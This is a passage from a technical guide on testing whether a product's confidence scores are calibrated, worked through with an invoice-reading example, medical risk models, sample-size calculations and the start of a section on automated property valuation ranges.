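| 0.70 | 400 | 248 | 62% | 120 | 152 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 860 | 86% | 100 | 140 |
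| 0.98 | 600 | 582 | 97% | 12 | 18 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,690 | 84.5% | 232 | 310 |

All three scores look too high. The firm needs more than one measure to find out how far off they are, whether chance could explain the gap, and whether it can still skip the checks on fields scored at 0.98.

### Observed and expected totals

If the scores are calibrated, the expected number of correct fields is the sum of the scores: 400 × 0.70 + 1,000 × 0.90 + 600 × 0.98 = 1,768. The clerks found 1,690, so the ratio of observed to expected is 0.96, which seems like a small error.

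The same ratio for errors is 310/232 = 1.34, so the product makes about a third more errors than its scores imply. Both ratios reflect the same 78 extra errors, but 1.34 is the one that matters because the firm pays for errors. When most outputs are right, the ratio for correct outputs stays close to 1 even if the scores are very badly calibrated. If this product made twice as many errors as its scores imply, its ratio for correct outputs would still be 0.87.

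A z-test shows whether chance could explain the gap. If a field has a probability p of being right, it adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. The three groups add 84, 90 and 11.76, so

z = (1,768 − 1,690) / √(84 + 90 + 11.76) = 78 / 13.6 = 5.7.

For a calibrated score, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time, so a z of 5.7 practically rules out chance. The test assumes that errors are independent. If one bad scan spoils ten fields at once, the true uncertainty is larger and z is too high.

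Comparing totals can't reveal errors that cancel out. A product whose confidence scores are too high for handwriting and too low for print could still have a ratio of exactly 1.

### Calibration intercept and slope

The next check uses log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of ln 9 = 2.20. The firm fits a logistic regression, which any statistics package can do, with the label as the outcome and the score's log-odds as the only input:

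log-odds of being right = a + b × log-odds of the score

The coefficient b is the calibration slope. It is 1 if the scores are spread out by the right amount, and below 1 if they are too extreme. To get the calibration intercept, the firm refits the model with b fixed at 1 and reads off a. An intercept of 0 means the scores are right on average, and a negative one means they are too high on average.

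For the 2,000 fields, the slope is 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.13. The intercept is −0.37, with an interval from −0.50 to −0.25. Since e^−0.37 is about 0.69, the odds that a field is right are 0.69 times the stated odds. For a score of 0.90, the stated odds are 9 to 1 and the actual odds are 6.2 to 1, or 86%, which is what the clerks found. A single shift in the log-odds explains all three gaps of 8, 4 and 1 percentage points.

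Other products have a bad slope. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model that predicts blocked coronary arteries in patients with chest pain. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the slope was 0.63 and the intercept was −1.04, so the predicted risks were too extreme and too high. If the slope were the only fault, predicted risks of 90% and 10% would correspond to actual risks of 80% and 20%.

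### Expected calibration error and its faults

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = (400 × 0.08 + 1,000 × 0.04 + 600 × 0.01) / 2,000 = 0.039

The expected calibration error (ECE) detects calibration errors that cancel out in the overall average, as long as they fall in different groups. But it measures only the size of the errors, so it doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

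The ECE also depends on how the tester groups the scores. This product returns only three values, but many products return scores such as 0.8731, which the tester has to sort into ranges called bins. Suppose 1,000 fields are scored at 85% and 80% of them are right, while another 1,000 are scored at 95% and all of them are right. If one bin covers 80% to 100%, the average score and the share of correct fields are both 90%, so the ECE is 0. If each score has its own bin, the ECE is 0.05.

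Chance also pushes the ECE upwards. If a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, the share of correct cases in a bin of 100 has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. The average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times that, so the tester should expect an ECE of about 0.024. With 25 cases per bin, it would be about 0.048. A vendor that tests on a million cases will therefore report a lower ECE than a buyer who tests on a thousand, even if the scores are equally well calibrated on both sets.

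*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias by simulating models with known calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins that each held the same number of cases produced less bias than the more common bins that each cover the same range of scores. Even the paper's best method needed more than 10,000 cases to reliably detect a calibration error of 2%. The z-test needs fewer cases to detect a fault like the one in the invoice data, because all the gaps there are in the same direction.

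Some estimators try to remove the bias. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) estimates how much chance contributes to the measured error and subtracts it. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction to the scores on one set of cases, then measures how much the correction helps on another set. A poor correction can only lower this estimate on average, so a high result is good evidence that the scores are miscalibrated.

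A buyer can also simulate the ECE that calibrated scores would produce, for comparison. The firm randomly labels each of its 2,000 fields "right" or "wrong", using the field's score as the probability of "right". It then computes the ECE and repeats both steps a thousand times. The scores are calibrated to the simulated labels by construction. Their ECE would average about 0.009 and rarely exceed 0.02, so the observed 0.039 is not just noise.

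### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. A correct field scored at 0.90 adds 0.1² = 0.01, and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The average over all 2,000 fields is 0.118.

A product gets its best expected Brier score by stating the true probability. If a field is right with probability q and the product states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call such a measure strictly proper. Accuracy at a fixed threshold is not strictly proper. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the probabilities of a cancer model called ADNEX were corrected, every strictly proper measure improved, while several common measures, including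 accuracy, got much worse.

The Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the score and the share of correct fields: (400 × 0.08² + 1,000 × 0.04² + 600 × 0.01²) / 2,000 = 0.002.
- Resolution measures how far the share of correct fields in each group is from the overall 84.5%. Here it is 0.015. Higher is better, because it means the product separates easy fields from hard ones.
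- Uncertainty is 0.845 × 0.155 = 0.131. It depends only on the base rate.

Miscalibration makes up less than 2% of this product's Brier score, so a buyer who looked only at the total would hardly notice it. A product that gave every field a score of 84.5% would be perfectly calibrated on these fields, but its Brier score would be worse, at 0.131. The Brier score is therefore better for choosing between products than for checking calibration. Products' scores are comparable only if the buyer tests them on the same cases, because the uncertainty part of the score changes with the base rate.

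### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct fields against the score. The invoice firm's diagram has three points, all below the diagonal, and each needs a confidence interval:

- At 0.70, 62% are right, with a 95% interval from 57% to 67%.
- At 0.90, 86% are right, with an interval from 84% to 88%.
- At 0.98, 97% are right, with an interval from 95.3% to 98.1%.

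The first two intervals lie entirely below the diagonal. The third just reaches it, so chance could explain the gap at 0.98. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one of the three misses is about 14%. To draw a conclusion about the whole diagram, a tester needs intervals wide enough that the chance of any of them missing is at most 5%.

Some software instead draws consistency bands around the diagonal. These show where the points would probably fall if the scores were calibrated. At 0.90 the band runs from 88% to 92%, and the observed 86% is outside it. Consistency bands are useful for spotting miscalibration, but confidence intervals are better for judging how large it might be.

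With continuous scores, the choice of bins can greatly change a reliability diagram. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got very different diagrams.

A tester can avoid bins by drawing a smoothed curve, which estimates the share of correct cases at each score from cases with similar scores. The integrated calibration index, a smoothed version of the ECE, is the average absolute gap between this curve and the diagonal over all cases. This index still depends somewhat on the amount of smoothing.

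Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan prefer isotonic regression, which assumes only that higher scores don't go with lower success rates. The software sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring one has the lower success rate. Suppose there are 100 fields at each score, and those scored 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 are right 78%, 88%, 84% and 96% of the time. The middle two groups are in the wrong order, so the software merges them and gives both 86%. The method has no settings to choose, so two testers with the same data get the same diagram. In one set of the Niamey forecasts, the method merged all stated chances of rain from 17% to 38%, and it rained on only 12.5% of those days.

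### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*. A score that meets one level also meets every level above it in the table.

| Level | What it requires | What it is good enough for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | The total number of errors is as expected | Budgeting for corrections or planning staff |
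| Weak | The intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 | A first check on a small sample |
| Moderate | The share right equals the score at every score | Acting on a threshold, or setting prices |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of inputs | Giving each individual case an accurate probability |

Calibration in this reference means moderate calibration. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are, on average, at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one.

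The invoice firm, for example, has a break-even error rate of 3%. If the score is moderately calibrated and the firm skips fields scored above 97%, every group it skips has an error rate below 3%, so the firm does better than if it checked everything. Every group it checks has an error rate of 3% or more, so it also does at least as well as if it checked nothing. Mean and weak calibration don't guarantee this.

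Strong calibration would be better still, but Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues call it utopian. It would require a model to be exactly right about how every input affects the outcome, and no realistic data set could confirm this. A buyer can instead draw separate diagrams for a few important groups, such as printed and handwritten invoices.

### The region around the threshold

The invoice firm could have got these results instead:

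| Score | Fields | Right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 400 | 257 | 64% |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 941 | 94% |
| 0.98 | 600 | 570 | 95% |

The number of correct fields now matches the expected total of 1,768. The intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.00, so the score passes every check at the mean and weak levels. But 5% of the fields scored at 0.98 are wrong, so the firm would lose an average of 50 cents on each check it skipped. In the original data, the intercept was clearly bad, but only 3% of the fields scored at 0.98 were wrong, and the firm would have broken even. The ECE is nearly the same in the two cases, at 0.041 and 0.039.

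Scores can also be miscalibrated only in a range where the error does no harm. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model that predicts cancer in patients with iron deficiency anaemia. Its predicted risks were accurate up to about 17%, but a predicted 30% corresponded to an observed 20%. About 92% of patients had a predicted risk below 17.5%, and according to the paper, the rest would be in the very high-risk group whatever their exact score. The error would matter more to a doctor who used a threshold of 25%.

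ADNEX, the cancer model from the 2024 guidance, has a more general fault but still helps with the decision it was meant for. It estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. Doctors often choose more extensive surgery when the estimated risk is at least 10%. Of the 316 women with estimates below 10%, 20 (6.3%) had a malignant tumour, so the group's actual risk was also below 10%.

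Van Calster and colleagues measure the value of such decisions with net benefit, which counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted according to the threshold. A threshold of 10% means that a doctor would accept nine unnecessary operations to treat one cancer, so each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. ADNEX flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without it, so its net benefit was (414 − 164/9) / 894 = 0.44. Choosing extensive surgery for all the women would have given (434 − 460/9) / 894 = 0.43. Using the model was slightly better than that, despite its poor calibration.

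*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines a score as calibrated at a value r if a fraction r of the cases scored at r have the outcome. This definition suits a buyer with one threshold, but few cases score exactly r, so the buyer has to use a narrow range around it.

The firm should also measure the error rate across all the fields it plans to leave unchecked, but that average can hide losses near the threshold. Suppose 500 fields are scored at 98% and 20 are wrong, while another 500 are scored at 99.8% and one is wrong. The overall error rate is 2.1%, so skipping all the checks saves money. But the firm loses an average of 25 cents per field on the first 500, so it would save more by raising the threshold and checking those fields.

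### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

The Hosmer-Lemeshow test is a common calibration test in medicine. It sorts cases into groups, usually ten, and adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by its variance. For the 2,000 invoice fields, the sum is

32²/84 + 40²/90 + 6²/11.76 = 33.

If the scores were calibrated, the chance of a sum this large would be less than one in a million, so the test rejects the hypothesis that they are calibrated.

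Suppose the clerks had labelled only a tenth as many fields, 200, and found 25 of 40, 86 of 100 and 58 of 60 to be right. The scores are about as badly calibrated as before, but the sum is only 3.4. Calibrated scores would give a sum at least that large a third of the time, so the product passes the test.

A very large sample causes the opposite problem. If 89.7% of 100,000 fields scored at 90% are right, the test rejects the score with a p-value of about 0.002, although few buyers would care about a gap of 0.3 percentage points. In a real example from *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022), the test clearly rejected a model that predicts low birth weight. Yet the model's calibration curve was compatible with the diagonal everywhere and was especially close to it at the low risks that mattered most.

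The p-value also doesn't show the size or direction of the miscalibration. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated in their 2024 guidance and recommend a calibration plot with confidence intervals instead.

### A test that can verify the claim

A high p-value on the Hosmer-Lemeshow test may only mean that the sample was too small to reveal poor calibration. Some researchers still treat it as proof that calibration is good. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and internal bleeding, states that a p-value above 0.05 means accepting the hypothesis of good calibration.

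Suppose a vendor states an error rate of 2% for the fields with its highest scores, but the true rate is 5%. The buyer labels 100 of these fields and rejects the claim if it finds six or more errors, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the claim were true. The product still has a 62% chance of passing. With only five fields, the buyer would need to find two errors to reject the claim, and the product would pass about 98% of the time, so under this kind of test a vendor benefits from a small sample.

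An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the score is off by more than the tolerance, and the data have to show otherwise. The buyer can run it in three steps:

1. Set the largest acceptable gap before looking at the data.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the gap between the observed share and the score.
3. Accept the claim only if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance.

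If the whole interval lies outside the tolerance, the claim fails. If the interval crosses the limit, the test is undecided, and the buyer needs more labels. The table applies this test to the 2,000 fields with a tolerance of three percentage points in either direction.

| Score | Gap in points (95% interval) | Ordinary test of "calibrated" | Equivalence test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | −8.0 (−12.8 to −3.4) | Rejected | Fails |
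| 0.90 | −4.0 (−6.3 to −2.0) | Rejected | Undecided |
| 0.98 | −1.0 (−2.7 to +0.1) | Not rejected | Passes |

The score of 0.98 passes with a tolerance of three points, but the firm can tolerate an error rate of at most 3%, one point above the stated 2%. The interval for the true error rate runs from 1.9% to 4.7%, so the firm could gain as much as 27 cents or lose as much as 42 cents per skipped check. It should keep checking these fields for now and label more of them. If it found 60 errors in 3,000 fields, the interval would run from 1.6% to 2.6%, and it could start skipping checks.

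Since only overconfidence matters much for this decision, the firm needs an upper limit on the error rate but no lower one.

Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues extend this approach to the whole reliability diagram. They calculate a band that contains the entire true curve at a chosen confidence level, assuming only that success rates don't fall as scores rise. If the band stays within the tolerance everywhere, the buyer can accept the score as a whole. They recommend at least 5,000 cases for a reasonably narrow band. *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples* (Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow, 2020) adapts the Hosmer-Lemeshow test to check whether the fit is good enough for practical purposes, even if it isn't perfect.

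The burden of proof should depend on the purpose of the test. Vashistha and Farahi start by assuming that a model is calibrated within every group, because they think anyone who accuses a model of bias should have to provide solid evidence. That seems reasonable for an outside critic, or for a buyer that wants to prove a vendor broke its contract. But a buyer that is about to stop checking outputs is relying on the model being calibrated, so it should use an equivalence test.

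### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| How many more errors are there than stated? | Observed/expected ratio for errors |
| Could chance explain the total? | z-test |
| Are the scores too high overall, or too extreme? | Calibration intercept and slope |
| At which scores is the product wrong, and by how much? | Reliability diagram with confidence intervals |
| How large is the average gap? | ECE, compared with its value for simulated calibrated scores |
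| Which of several products gives the best probabilities? | Brier score on the same cases |
| Can the buyer rely on the score at its threshold? | Equivalence test on the cases the decision affects |

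## How many labelled cases are needed, overall and for each group

Labels cost money, so before its staff start checking cases, a buyer should work out how many labels it needs. A few hundred are often enough to test a single score, but testing a whole calibration curve or a small group of cases can take thousands.

### One score

Suppose a product gives n independent cases a score of 90%, and the score is right. The number of correct outputs follows a binomial distribution, so the share of correct outputs has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true share. For a margin of d, the buyer therefore needs

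n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / d²

cases. That is about 860 for a margin of two percentage points and about 140 for five points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

This approximation is inaccurate when errors are rare. Suppose clerks check 300 fields and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so 1% is about the highest plausible rate. More generally, after n cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

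The invoice firm wants to show that fewer than 3% of its high-scoring fields are wrong. A sample of 99 fields would be enough if none had an error. But if the true error rate is 2%, as the vendor states, the chance of such a sample having no errors is 14%, so a good product would usually fail. With 1,600 fields, the firm could accept up to 36 errors, and a product with a 2% error rate would pass about 80% of the time.

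### The whole curve

Checking a product with 20 different scores would require about 860 labelled cases for each score, or more than 17,000 in total. Clinical researchers usually estimate only the observed/expected ratio and the calibration slope, which use all the cases at once.

Sample sizes were long set by a rule of thumb. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 events (cases with the outcome), and ideally 200 or more. For the invoice firm, an event would be an error, so 100 events would take 5,000 fields at an error rate of 2%.

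The precision of the ratio is easy to calculate. With N cases and a base rate of φ, the standard error of its logarithm is

√((1 − φ) / (Nφ)),

which is close to 1/√(number of events) when events are rare. If the score is calibrated, the 95% interval for the ratio typically runs from 0.82 to 1.22 with 100 events, and from 0.87 to 1.15 with 200. That is enough to notice a product that makes twice as many errors as stated, but not one that makes 10% more.

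The calibration slope takes more data to estimate. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) simulated tests of a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, in a population where 22% of patients had one. With 200 clot cases, the confidence interval for the slope was 0.33 wide on average. Narrowing it to 0.2 took 2,430 patients, of whom 531 had a clot. An interval 0.1 wide for the AUC, which measures ranking, took only 385 patients, so a study large enough to measure ranking well can still be too small to measure calibration well.

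Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, replace the rule of thumb with a calculation for each model. Their example is a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate:

1. Estimate the base rate and the spread of predicted risks. An earlier study suggested that 43% of patients would deteriorate.
2. Assume that the model is calibrated. This is a cautious choice, because a slope below 1 would take fewer patients to measure.
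3. Choose how wide the intervals may be. Riley and colleagues chose 0.22 for the observed/expected ratio and 0.3 for the slope.
4. Calculate the sample for each measure and take the largest. The ratio needs 423 patients and the slope needs 949.
5. Simulate about 100 studies of that size and plot their calibration curves together. If the curves vary too much near the decision threshold, increase the sample.

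The formula above confirms the first figure. With 423 patients, the standard error is √(0.57 / (423 × 0.43)) = 0.056, which gives an interval from 0.90 to 1.12.

In simulated studies of 949 patients, the observed risk for most values of predicted risk varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between studies. With 100 events (233 patients), it varied by 20 to 25 points. Narrowing the calibration slope's confidence interval to a width of 0.2 would take 2,137 patients, but the calibration curves would still vary by 5 to 10 points, so Riley and colleagues doubt that the extra patients would be worth the cost.

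They consider the spread of predicted risks the hardest input to guess. But a buyer can estimate it before paying for labels, by running the product on thousands of unlabelled cases and looking at the scores.

The spread matters because it is hard to fit a slope to scores that are close together. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the slope's standard error that simplifies to 1/√(N × w × V). Here N is the number of fields, p is a field's score, w is the average of p(1 − p), and V is the variance of the scores' log-odds, weighted by p(1 − p). If a product scored half of all fields at 0.95 and half at 0.99, an interval 0.3 wide would take about 15,000 fields. The buyer should test the two scores separately. For a margin of one percentage point, that takes about 1,800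 fields at 0.95 and 380 at 0.99.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues also point out that an interval can turn out wider than planned, because the inputs are guesses and samples vary. They suggest choosing a sample large enough to give, say, a 90% chance of meeting the target. But a buyer may only want to know whether using the product is better than not using it. In the researchers' case study, which also used a COVID-19 model, answering that question took far fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely.

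### Why calibration error takes more labels

The expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't assume that the calibration curve has a particular shape, but this freedom is expensive. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang derives a floor for the error in estimating it, of order

(L × ε / m)^(1/3),

where m is the number of labelled cases and ε is the product's error rate. L limits how steeply the gap between stated and observed frequency can change. If L is 1, the gap changes by at most one percentage point for each point of score. With L = 1, an error rate of 10% and 1,000 cases, the floor is 0.0001^(1/3), or about 0.046.

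The cube root comes from a trade-off in bin width. Suppose the tester divides the scores from 0 to 1 into B bins of equal width. The gap can vary by up to L/B within a bin, so wide bins can hide miscalibration. Narrow bins are noisy because they hold fewer cases. If the cases are spread evenly, each bin has m/B cases and a random error of about √(εB/m). The two errors are equal when B = (L²m/ε)^(1/3). In the example, that is about 22 bins with 46 cases each, and both errors are about 0.046.

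Measuring the average gap between score and outcome takes far fewer cases than measuring the ECE. With the same 1,000 cases, the standard error of the average gap is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.0095. Random errors in different bins partly cancel out in an average, but they add up in the ECE because it takes absolute values. Reducing the standard error of the average gap to 0.01 takes 900 cases, while reducing the ECE's floor to 0.01 takes 100,000.

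The floor gives only an order of magnitude, because the formula leaves out a constant and Wang's upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor. The floor also describes the worst case among all curves within the steepness limit, and it assumes that enough of the scores lie close to the product's actual accuracy. Nobody knows L in advance. Wang's estimates of L for three language models on a multiple-choice benchmark ranged from 1.4 to 2.5, with wide margins of error.

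A buyer can use fewer labelled cases than the minimum if it can justify a simpler curve. If a product returns only three scores, as in the invoice firm's test, the firm only has to estimate three proportions, one for each score. Fitting an intercept and slope means estimating only two numbers, but it can miss a curve with a different shape.

A calibration check has to assume some limit on how steeply accuracy can change with the score. Suppose fields scored 0.9001 are always right, fields scored 0.9002 are right only 80% of the time, and the pattern continues up the scale. If each score appears only once in the sample, nobody can see the pattern. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a finite sample can't reliably reveal miscalibration if the curve relating accuracy to score is assumed only to be continuous.

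Earlier papers found similar rates. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) describes a similar trade-off when bins are used to correct a score. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the bias of the ECE is at most of order log n / n^(1/3) for n cases. Wang adds a lower bound and the effect of the error rate. Including the error rate lowers the example's floor from 0.1 to 0.046.

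The number of cases needed also depends on how miscalibration is measured. According to *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024), on the order of 1/δ² cases are enough to detect that a score is at least δ away from the nearest calibrated score, but two related measures need more. For δ = 0.02, 1/δ² is 2,500.

The ECE floor is lower for more accurate products, but it falls more slowly than the error rate. With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 cases, the floor is about 0.02, twice the error rate. A buyer of a very accurate product should therefore not expect to learn much from its ECE, and should instead count the errors among cases scored above the confidence threshold.

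### Choosing which cases to label

Nobody can measure calibration without labels, as Wang's two-world argument showed, but a buyer can learn more from the same number of labels by choosing which cases to label. Suppose a tenth of the invoice firm's fields score 98% or more. Of those, 2% are wrong, compared with 15% of the rest. The firm can afford 2,000 labels. The table compares a random sample of that size with one drawn mostly from the top-scoring fields.

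| 95% margin, in percentage points | 2,000 fields at random | 1,600 top-scoring fields and 400 others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate of top-scoring fields | ±1.9 | ±0.7 |
| Error rate of other fields | ±1.6 | ±3.5 |
| Error rate of all fields | ±1.5 | ±3.2 |

The second sample is much better for deciding whether to skip checks on the highest-scoring cases, but worse for everything else. To estimate the overall error rate from it, the firm has to weight the two parts by their real shares, a tenth and nine-tenths. The firm can also sample more heavily from scores just above and below its threshold, where a small calibration error is most likely to change the decision.

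A tester can also adjust the sample as labels come in. Wang argues that this lowers the floor to about √(ε/m), or 0.01 in the earlier example. The proof relies on the gap moving away from zero quickly, but a limit on steepness doesn't ensure that. The gap could stay close to zero, slightly positive at some scores and slightly negative at others, and would still be hard to measure. The experiments are more encouraging, with estimates for three language models off by 0.8 to 0.9 points using 2,000 chosen questions. Adjusting the sample may therefore reduce the number of labels a buyer needs, but it isn't guaranteed to.

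Other methods pick the cases that are likely to tell the tester most. *Active Testing* (2021) warns that this biases the result unless the tester corrects for how it chose the cases. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add cheap labels from a second model, which may be wrong. For a random sample, their estimate is

error rate in the sample − λ × (second model's error rate in the sample − its error rate in all cases),

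where the second model's error rate is the share of outputs that it considers wrong. Suppose clerks find errors in 3.5% of the sampled fields. The second model rejects 4.6% of those fields but only 4% of all the firm's fields, so the sample probably contains too many difficult ones. With λ = ½, the estimate falls to 3.2%. If the second model is too strict everywhere, its bias cancels out in the subtraction.

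The number of labels saved depends on how closely the second model's judgements correlate with the true errors. If the correlation is 0.7, the best λ cuts the variance to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of its original value, so the firm needs about half as many labels. If the correlation is weak, a large λ makes the estimate worse. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues designed the method for averages, such as an error rate or a Brier score, not for the ECE.

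Testing a product with fewer queries doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels a buyer needs. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues needed 144 queries instead of 5,956 to estimate how much a model's AUC differed between two groups of people. But they assumed the auditor already had the labels, which are usually the expensive part for a buyer.

### Small groups

A score can be calibrated overall but not for handwritten invoices. Suppose handwriting accounts for 5% of the fields scored at 90%. Measuring accuracy for that group to within two points takes about 860 handwritten fields, so a random sample of fields scored at 90% would need about 17,300. If the firm samples from all its fields instead, and only a tenth of the handwritten ones score 90%, it needs about 173,000.

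The firm can avoid most of this work by separating the handwritten invoices first and labelling 860 fields from them. It may still have to look through many invoices to find enough handwritten ones, but that is quicker than checking every field. If it then combines handwritten and printed fields in one calibration curve, it has to weight each group by its actual share of all fields.

A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group on a given list. The groups can overlap, so one label from a handwritten German invoice counts towards both the handwritten and the German group. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, 2020) shows that the random sample needed to check all the groups grows in inverse proportion to the share of cases in the smallest group, and to the share of that group's cases in the score range. The sample grows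 only with the logarithm of the number of groups, as it does with the number of claims a buyer tests at once.

A multicalibrated score is harder to build than to check. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that a vendor needs on the order of 1/δ³ cases to get the error down to δ in every group, if the list of groups can grow as δ shrinks. Ordinary calibration takes on the order of 1/δ², because the vendor can give every case the overall average as its score. For an error of 0.02, those figures are 125,000 and 2,500 cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A short, fixed list of groups doesn't require these extra cases, so a buyer that wants a calibration guarantee for groups should name the few that matter to it.

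Small groups can also mislead a buyer looking for the worst-calibrated group. Suppose a score of 90% appears three points too high in a group of 2,000 fields and ten points too high in a group of 20. The ten-point gap is only 1.5 times the standard deviation expected under perfect calibration, while the three-point gap is 4.5 times. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, therefore measure each group's calibration error relative to this noise and report the largest result. Without this adjustment, their measure became noisy.

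No finite sample can show that scores are calibrated for every possible group. If 100 of 1,000 labelled fields are wrong, those 100 form a group with no correct answers, but anyone can pick out such a group after seeing the labels. A group can also be as small as a single case. If every field is different, a buyer can't tell from the labels whether each field had a 90% chance of being right or a hidden pattern made 900 certain to be right and 100 certain to be wrong.

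Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that if no two cases are alike and the tester assumes nothing about how similar cases behave, the confidence intervals for individual probabilities don't shrink towards zero width, however large the sample. When the same kinds of case recur, according to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), the intervals can shrink towards zero if the number of kinds is far smaller than the square of the sample size, but not if it is far larger. With 1,000 labelled cases, the threshold is around a million kinds.

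### Cases that come in clusters

All the calculations so far assume independent cases, but fields from one invoice share a scan and fields from one supplier share a layout. If the software misreads one of them, it is more likely to misread the others. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, k is the number in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster.

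If the firm's 2,000 fields come from 200 invoices with ten fields each, and ρ is 0.2, the effective sample size is 2,000 / 2.8, or about 710. This correction reduces the z-statistic from the firm's earlier test from 5.7 to 5.7/√2.8 = 3.4. That is still strong evidence that the scores are too high, but a weaker result might no longer have been statistically significant.

Large clusters reduce the effective sample size more, even when the correlation is weak. If the 2,000 fields come from only 20 of the firm's several hundred suppliers, with 100 fields each and a ρ of 0.05, they provide about as much information as 340 independent fields. Labelling more fields from the same suppliers would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ, here 20/0.05 = 400. The firm should instead label a few fields from each of many suppliers.

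The firm can estimate ρ from a small pilot. It can also skip the formula by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole suppliers from its test data, with replacement, and recalculating the error rate for each sample. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the error rate is, provided the data include enough suppliers. A hospital should resample whole patients in the same way, since one patient may contribute hundreds of scores.

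Vendors' large validation studies can have the same weakness. Suppose a vendor tests its model on a million patients from three hospitals, and the correlation between patients at the same hospital is just 0.01. The million patients then provide no more information about hospitals in general than 3/0.01 = 300 independent patients would. A hospital that tests the model on its own patients avoids this loss of precision, because it only needs to know how the model performs there.

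## Tests for stated error ranges: automated property valuation

A mortgage lender can test an automated valuation model (AVM) by counting how often a home's sale price falls inside the range that the vendor stated for that home. The lender can't count correct outputs the way the invoice firm does, because an AVM almost never gets a home's value exactly right. US lenders have had a published method for checking these ranges since 2005.

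### How a lender uses the stated error

The range usually comes from a forecast standard deviation (FSD), the AVM's stated standard deviation of its percentage error for one property. A house on an estate of similar houses might have an FSD of 6%, and a remote farmhouse 20%. Gordon, director of collateral modelling at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, explains in the article *Metrics Matter* (2005) that if the FSD is 10%, about 68% of sale prices should be within 10% of the AVM's value. He warns that some vendors quote a different standard deviation, which describes how well the model fits its own data, so lenders should ask which one they are getting.

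Many lenders use the FSD as a cut-off. A white paper on AVM standards hosted by the vendor HouseCanary proposes accepting an AVM value only if the FSD is below 15% or the confidence score is above 85%, along with other conditions such as at least five similar recent or pending sales. Lenders could also lend less against uncertain values. The testing firm AVMetrics has suggested letter grades, where an "A" valuation might support a larger loan relative to the home's value than a "D" would.

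The FSD also lets a lender estimate its risk of loss. Suppose it lends $320,000 on a home that the AVM values at $400,000. The home is worth less than the loan if its true value is more than 20% below the estimate. With an FSD of 8%, that is 2.5 standard deviations, and the chance is 0.6% if errors follow a normal curve. If the real standard deviation is 10.7%, the chance is 3.1%, about five times as high, even though the vendor understated the standard deviation by only a quarter.

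### The coverage test

Gordon's test works as follows:

1. Collect AVM values and FSDs for homes whose sale prices the vendor could not have known.
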